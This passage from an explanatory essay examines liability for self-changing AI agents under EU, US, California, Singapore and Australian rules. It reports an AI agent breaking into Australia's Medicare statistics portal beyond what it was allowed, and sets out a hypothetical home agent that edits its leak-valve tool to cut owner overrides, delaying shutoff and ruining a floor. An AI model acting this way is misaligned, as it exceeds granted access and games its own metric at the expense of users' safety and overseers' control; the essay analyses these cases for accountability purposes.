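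Learning from its own decisions can also distort the bank's system. If it rejects most applicants from one neighbourhood, it gets no data on whether those applicants would have repaid, so its predictions for that neighbourhood may not improve. The EU's AI Act requires providers to eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to deal with any loops that remain. One of the Act's explanatory recitals adds that monitoring after the sale should help address the risks of systems that continue to learn.

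None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

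Even then, the six-month minimum for keeping logs will be much shorter than the time allowed for suing under the Product Liability Directive. A claimant has three years to sue after she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, usually within an overall limit of ten years. By the time she sues, the company may have lawfully deleted the log. The presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The claimant would then probably have to rely on the presumption for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case.

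### Changes approved in advance

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Repeating this assessment for a system that changes every week would be impractical, so the Act exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and included them in the original assessment.

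In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer does not need to apply again for each change that follows the plan, but it generally must apply again for a significant change outside it.

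For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners and release only versions that find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that starts looking for tumours would be outside the plan, however good it is at finding them. A fixed threshold prevents the kind of gradual decline that HarnessX's gate missed.

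This approach suits changes that somebody can describe in advance. If an agent can rewrite any part of its program, its maker can't list the changes, but it could list the tools the agent may edit, the tests each edit must pass and the edits that need a person's approval. A regulator would then be approving a procedure for generating changes, and would need evidence that the tests catch bad edits. Research on auditing harnesses suggests that this evidence is still weak.

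### The defence that California removed

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim about misleading refund advice from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. In a civil case, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, the shop could not answer the woman's claim by saying that the agent had refused her on its own, and neither could the model maker or the harness builder if she sued them.

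The statute removes a defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Under the California Civil Code, defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff who relies on that rule must prove the lack of care.

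The forbidden argument may therefore differ little from the permitted one. A company cannot argue that it is blameless because its agent rewrote a tool autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the edit, which is close to Matthias's argument about learning machines. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes the bill's author calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The prohibition's main effect may be to shift the argument from what the agent did to what the company tested, limited and knew.

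### A leak and a rewritten tool

Suppose a company sells a home agent in January 2027 and can send it updates at any time. The agent closes a water valve when a sensor on the floor detects moisture. It can rewrite its own tools, and it keeps edits that reduce how often the owner overrides it. The owner often reopens the valve after mopping the kitchen, so in March the agent rewrites the tool to wait until the sensor has been wet for 20 minutes. In May a pipe bursts. If the valve had closed at once, the owner could have dried the floor with a towel, but the delay ruins the floor, which costs €8,000 to replace.

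The table compares a claim under the Directive with a claim for negligence in California.

| Issue | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The damage | The owner proves the cost of the floor | The owner proves the cost of the floor |
| What was wrong | The owner proves that the product was less safe than people can expect, unless a presumption applies | The owner proves that the company did not take ordinary care |
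| The causal link | The owner proves it, unless a presumption applies | The owner proves it |
| "The tool worked when we sold it" | The company must prove this, and it is no defence if the software was in its control | The company can use this as evidence of care |
| "The agent rewrote the tool by itself" | Not among the exemptions | The company may not use this as a defence |
| "Nobody could have known" | The company must prove that existing knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | The company can offer evidence that the harm was not foreseeable |
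| "The owner ignored our warnings" | Her fault can reduce the payment | Her fault can reduce the payment |

In Europe, the owner could first argue that the valve failed to prevent a flood, which was its purpose. Under the Directive, that failure is relevant to whether the product is defective. She would then ask for the old and new versions of the tool, the tests and the overrides that led to the edit. If the company refused a disclosure order, the court would presume a defect, and a flood is a typical result of a leak detector that waits too long.

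In California, she could obtain many of the same documents through pre-trial discovery, but she would also have to show what a careful company would have done. She might argue that the company should have stopped the agent from editing a safety tool, or at least tested each edit on a simulated leak. This argument is fairly strong because the score rewarded fewer overrides and gave no weight to floods. She could also bring a strict product liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness. Since the tool was safe when it was sold, she would probably need to argue that the original design was defective because it allowed the agent to change the tool.

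Her case would be harder in both places if the company had blocked edits to safety tools and the agent had found an unknown way around the block. In Europe, the company would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness. In California, the owner would have to persuade the court that a careful company should have foreseen it.

### Objections to the rules

Industry mainly objects that the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions together come close to reversing the burden of proof. A company may have to hand over valuable information to defeat a weak claim, or pay to settle because it can't prove that an opaque system was safe. Software companies also worry about the cost of insuring products that they change often and sell in many countries.

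Consumer advocates make the opposite complaint. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wanted the Product Liability Directive to fully reverse the burden of proof and end the exemption for undiscoverable defects, but the Directive does neither. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to bring. People need such claims when AI causes a loss that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

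Whether the presumptions favour companies or claimants will depend on what courts accept as "excessive difficulties" and as sufficient evidence that a defect is likely. Both sides are relying on predictions for now, but member states have to publish final judgments from their higher courts, so there should eventually be evidence on this.

The dispute over the AI Act is mostly about timing. Businesses said they could not comply with the high-risk rules before technical standards were ready, while consumer groups opposed the delay because it leaves people unprotected from systems already in use. Both have a point. A bank can't easily prove compliance with a requirement that nobody has translated into tests, but its learning system can keep changing for more than a year before the duty to control feedback loops applies.

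AB 316 raised a different concern, that it might also block legitimate defences. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence defendants can still present. They addressed much of this concern, but also preserved the foreseeability argument, which injured people may find hardest to overcome.

### Audits and voluntary guidance

Independent audits, which Illinois's SB 315 addresses, can find a fault before it harms anybody, while lawsuits are slow to find one. How much an auditor finds depends on access, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. If an agent keeps changing, an audit of it goes out of date, so the audit needs to cover the procedure for approving changes as well as the current version.

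Singapore has chosen to issue guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. Companies can ignore this advice without penalty, but they remain legally responsible for their agents. The guidance could still have legal effect if a court used it to decide what a careful company would have done.

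### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server run instructions sent through a public interface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

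| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal in the early morning, Australian time |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, sees the email almost 36 hours later |
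| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government's account of the breach becomes public |

83 days passed between the breach and the email, and for at least 29 of them OpenAI already had an internal record of the breach. OpenAI attributed that part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The government had also failed to notice the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

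OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, represented the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and did not try to blame the agent. Asked why nobody had told ministers directly, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. The week before the hearing, the company had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

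The hearing meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability, though the consequences were mostly embarrassment and promises to do better. OpenAI had been free to decide whether to tell the government, as it and Anthropic both acknowledged, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

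On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents and would create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models, a fair question since few outsiders have tested them.

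The review also suggested a new criminal offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted an agent to break into Medicare, but they would have to show which precautions were reasonable in June, before the attack on Hugging Face made the danger widely known.
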